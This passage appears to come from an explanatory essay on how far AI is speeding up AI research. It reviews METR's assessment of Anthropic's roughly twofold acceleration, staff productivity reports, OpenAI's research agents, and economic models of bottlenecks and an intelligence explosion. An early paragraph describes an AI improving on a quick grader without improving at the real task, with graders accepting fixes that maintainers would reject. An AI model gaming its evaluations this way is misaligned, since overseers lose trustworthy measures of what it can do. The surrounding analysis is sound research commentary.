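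Over the next few years, simulation will therefore probably reduce the number of experiments needed in physics, chemistry and biology much more than it shortens the slowest ones. It can replace experiments entirely only in fields where people already know the rules and have enough computing power.

### Where AI research fits

AI research is closer to mathematics than to medicine. It needs experiments, but they run on computers and many give a result quickly.

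| Field | How researchers test an idea | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Check the proof | Minutes to months |
| AI | Train and test a model | Minutes to months |
| Cell biology | Grow and treat cells | Days to weeks |
| Animal research | Treat and observe animals | Months or more |
| Medicine | Run trials on people | Years, sometimes decades |

In a year, an AI could run almost 9,000 one-hour tests in a row, but only 52 one-week experiments on cells. AI researchers also have an advantage over people who simulate physical systems, because a small language model is a real language model, not a simulation of one, although results from small models may not hold for large ones. Yudkowsky guessed in his reply to Chollet that if AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast, progress might be about 50 times as fast. The number was only an illustration, but he was surely right to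 expect a large speed-up well short of a thousandfold.

An AI that trains on whatever it can measure quickly may get better at the measurement without getting better at the real task. Reed cites a comparison in which software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the fixes that an automatic grader had accepted. He expects an isolated AI's test scores to keep rising while its abilities outside the laboratory lag behind. He doubts that it could even design a better general learning method without a wide range of real problems to test the method on.

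Reed's argument is convincing for skills such as politics and running a company, where the only reliable test is to try. It is weaker for the ability to learn, which a laboratory could test with existing data. The laboratory could keep data from dozens of fields out of a model's training, then measure how quickly the model learned each field. This would not cover every situation, but it would reasonably test whether a new learning method was general.

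An AI could therefore master improving itself well before it masters other sciences. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against assuming that a system that excels at one kind of task has broad abilities, and this warning would also apply to a system that excels at AI research. An AI that became vastly better than people at designing algorithms might have excellent ideas about cancer on its first day, but it would have to wait days or weeks for the first results from experiments on cells and years for results from trials in patients.

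This wouldn't slow a software-only explosion, which needs no biology. It would slow the chip technology loop, which depends on physical experiments.

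## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. AI probably caused much of the acceleration. Estimates of its share range from under half to about 80%, and most of the evidence for the higher figure isn't public.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

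The main source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR, the nonprofit that also measures AI time horizons, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models itself.

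METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier pace, making in one year the progress that would previously have taken almost two. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

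METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly for a period before late 2025, which could make its later progress look faster.

Another question is whether progress sped up permanently or jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with the same pace before and after. Training a larger model could cause such a jump without a feedback loop. The unreleased models make a single jump much less likely, because they continue the steeper trend. But dprkay (2026), in the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos combined with a trend 1.63 times as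 steep as before.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. This conclusion applies to "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and results that are easy to grade. Progress on open-ended work, including choosing what to research, could be slower. Anthropic's models are approaching the top scores on many of the tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

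### Why METR credits AI with most of it

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). The AI Futures Project uses the same figure. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this puts Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

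METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It was less sure about other explanations, but thought that factors besides AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic employees disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas.

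Most of the help AI gives researchers still depends on people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the details could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR thought much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

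METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that member's work. The assessment is still much better evidence than a company's own statements, but the 80% figure is a small team's judgement.

### From "well short" of two to about two

Anthropic's estimates rose quickly during 2026. In April it said AI was "well short" of causing a sustained doubling of its progress. In August its public risk report said AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

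The difference between "not yet two" and "about two" matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at two. The company reaches it when capabilities improve at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had plausibly crossed the threshold already, but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low.

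### Feeling twelve times faster

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains in their own work. In a March 2026 survey, the median respondent said AI had made them four times as productive. By October, the average answer in informal emoji polls on Slack was about 12 times with the best internal model.

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still misjudge the effect. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions offered too few options.

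The meaning of "four times as productive" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Greenblatt, proposes a demanding definition: AI gives a fourfold uplift if it is as valuable as having every technical employee, without AI, do four hours of work in each hour without getting tired. Writing programs four times as fast may not meet this definition, because an employee might still spend the rest of the day in meetings or waiting for experiments. In April, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI had reached a fourfold uplift.

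Counting code avoids asking people for their impressions. Anthropic reported that each contributor added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimated what this meant for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a common economic formula gives:

uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

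The result hardly depends on how well coding substitutes for other research work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers would spend less time coding as it got faster, so an eightfold rise in code output means AI must have sped up coding by more than eight times. The time saved for other work makes up for the lower value of the extra code.

The weakest point of the calculation is that eight times as much code may not be eight times as useful. AI often writes longer programs than a person would, and researchers now create convenient tools they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. If the new code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, a rough figure from METR's 2025 experiment, Kwa gets an uplift of about 2. His overall estimate is 2.5, well below what employees reported in March.

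### More code and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI has published similar measures of activity. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to a Chinese news report by 龙, *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, OpenAI's research agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August. The report adds that the median research employee's agents produced 124 times as many tokens as in December 2025, and that the number of experiments per active researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

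These figures measure how much researchers use AI, but an agent's workday may achieve much less than a person's. OpenAI also had far more computing power than in 2025, which would have increased the number of experiments even without agents. High-level decisions, such as what to work on and when to stop, made up only a small part of what the agents did. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than these measures.

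OpenAI has not published an estimate of its overall speed-up comparable to METR's estimate for Anthropic. But its models' pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026, which suggests that OpenAI is also making faster progress, though AI may not be the cause.

### How much must researchers have sped up?

If AI doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have more than doubled researchers' productivity, because researchers are only one source of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result to estimate the productivity increase it would require. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

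Effective compute grows through larger training runs and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic progress is three times as fast. If algorithms had already provided two thirds of the growth, they would need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much AI contributed to it. The calculation assumes that training compute did not start growing faster, an assumption METR's findings support.

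**From algorithms to labour.** Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, which gives 4 to 9 times. Greenblatt uses slightly different weights:

pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

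With Greenblatt's weights, the required uplift is 3.5 to 7.4 times.

Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's uplift to research labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year, and research inputs must triple each year to sustain that. These are roughly the rates Cunningham and colleagues used. If algorithms now improve twice as fast, efficiency rises ninefold a year, and inputs must too. Extra people and chips triple the inputs, so AI must triple them again. Because inputs grow only with the square root of labour, AI's uplift must rise ninefold over the year. An uplift of 4 at the start would have to reach about 7 after three months and 12 after six.

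Cotra suggests that today's uplift may be about tenfold, though she considers much higher or lower figures plausible. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside. That would be much more valuable than hiring nine more people for every researcher, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done. She also notes that her figure is close to the 12 times that employees reported. The match is only weak support, since people's impressions of how much AI helps them have been unreliable.

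The third step also shows why AI probably doesn't explain the whole year of faster algorithmic progress. On the same assumptions, keeping progress at twice its old pace for 12 months would take an uplift of 36, three times what even the employees reported. So AI's contribution must be fairly recent, or something else must have helped.

### Did extra chips do half the work?

Karthik Tadepalli, who built the GovAI model of an intelligence explosion, thinks more computing power for research also helped. In Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, he argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but the compute available for experiments could still have grown faster.

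His calculation uses Greenblatt's formula. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by K. If extra chips always cost the same, the company gets the most for its money by also multiplying research compute by K. The pace of software progress then rises by:

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

The pace of software progress doubles if labour and research compute both double, or if labour alone rises 3.5-fold. When both double, labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credited to AI.

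| Source | METR's share | Tadepalli's share | Effect on the pace in Tadepalli's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's help to researchers | 80% | 44% | 1.36 times |
| Extra research compute | Not separated | 36% | 1.28 times |
| Everything else | 20% | 20% | 1.15 times |

The three effects multiply to a factor of two.

The result depends on how easily Anthropic could get more chips for research. It would have to buy them or take them from training and serving customers, and each extra chip might cost more than the last. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, or if Anthropic had made less than a third of the optimal increase. He finds the second hard to believe after a full year. One employee METR interviewed said that writing code was no longer a bottleneck, and that only ideas and compute were. That suggests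 Anthropic had a strong reason to get more chips, but it could equally mean that researchers were short of them.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count as AI's contribution. METR may have included the effect of the extra chips, because they would have been less useful without AI. That is reasonable for explaining what happened at Anthropic, but Tadepalli's method is more useful for a software-only explosion, because a company with a fixed stock of chips would eventually have no more to move from other work to research. On his figures, AI's direct help made progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

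Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how its research compute grew. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check partway through.

### Limits that a doubling does not reach

The acceleration is evidence against the strictest view of the experiment bottleneck, that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a roughly twofold speed-up from labour rules this view out. But he assumes that research compute did not grow faster than before, which Tadepalli disputes.

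Weaker bottlenecks remain possible. In the formula for labour and experiment compute, ten times the labour makes progress 3.2 times as fast if there is no ceiling on the speed-up, and 2.4 times as fast if the ceiling is 5.7. METR's measurements are far too uncertain to distinguish between these two cases. Davidson thinks bottlenecks that appear later are the most plausible kind, and he has raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion only moderately.

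The acceleration is also weak evidence about how much training time limits progress. A company can complete four three-month training runs in a year, one after another, and improve its models between runs with further training. That schedule allows progress at twice the old pace, but perhaps not at twenty times that pace.

The growing difficulty of finding new ideas hasn't stopped progress so far either. But Anthropic's staff and computing power grew throughout the period, and some of the new algorithms may have depended on larger training runs, so its results don't show that the loop could sustain itself on a fixed number of chips. In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop was still too weak to do so.

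METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and thinks computing power could matter more as other bottlenecks weaken.

Two simple models show how little we can predict from today's numbers. The first applies Amdahl's law, assuming that AI speeds up 55% of the research process and leaves the rest unchanged. The second uses Cotra's square-root rule and assumes that algorithms and training compute previously contributed equally to progress. Neither model allows for ideas getting harder to find.

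| AI's uplift | Overall pace, Amdahl's law | Overall pace, square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |
| 100 times | 2.2 times | 5.5 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 times | 16 times |

Both models fit an uplift of 12 for researchers and a doubled pace of overall progress. In the first model, faster researchers have already sped up progress nearly as much as they can, while in the second, most of the speedup is still to come. If researchers' uplift keeps growing during 2027 but the overall pace stays near double, that would support the first model. METR's finding about bottlenecks favours the second.
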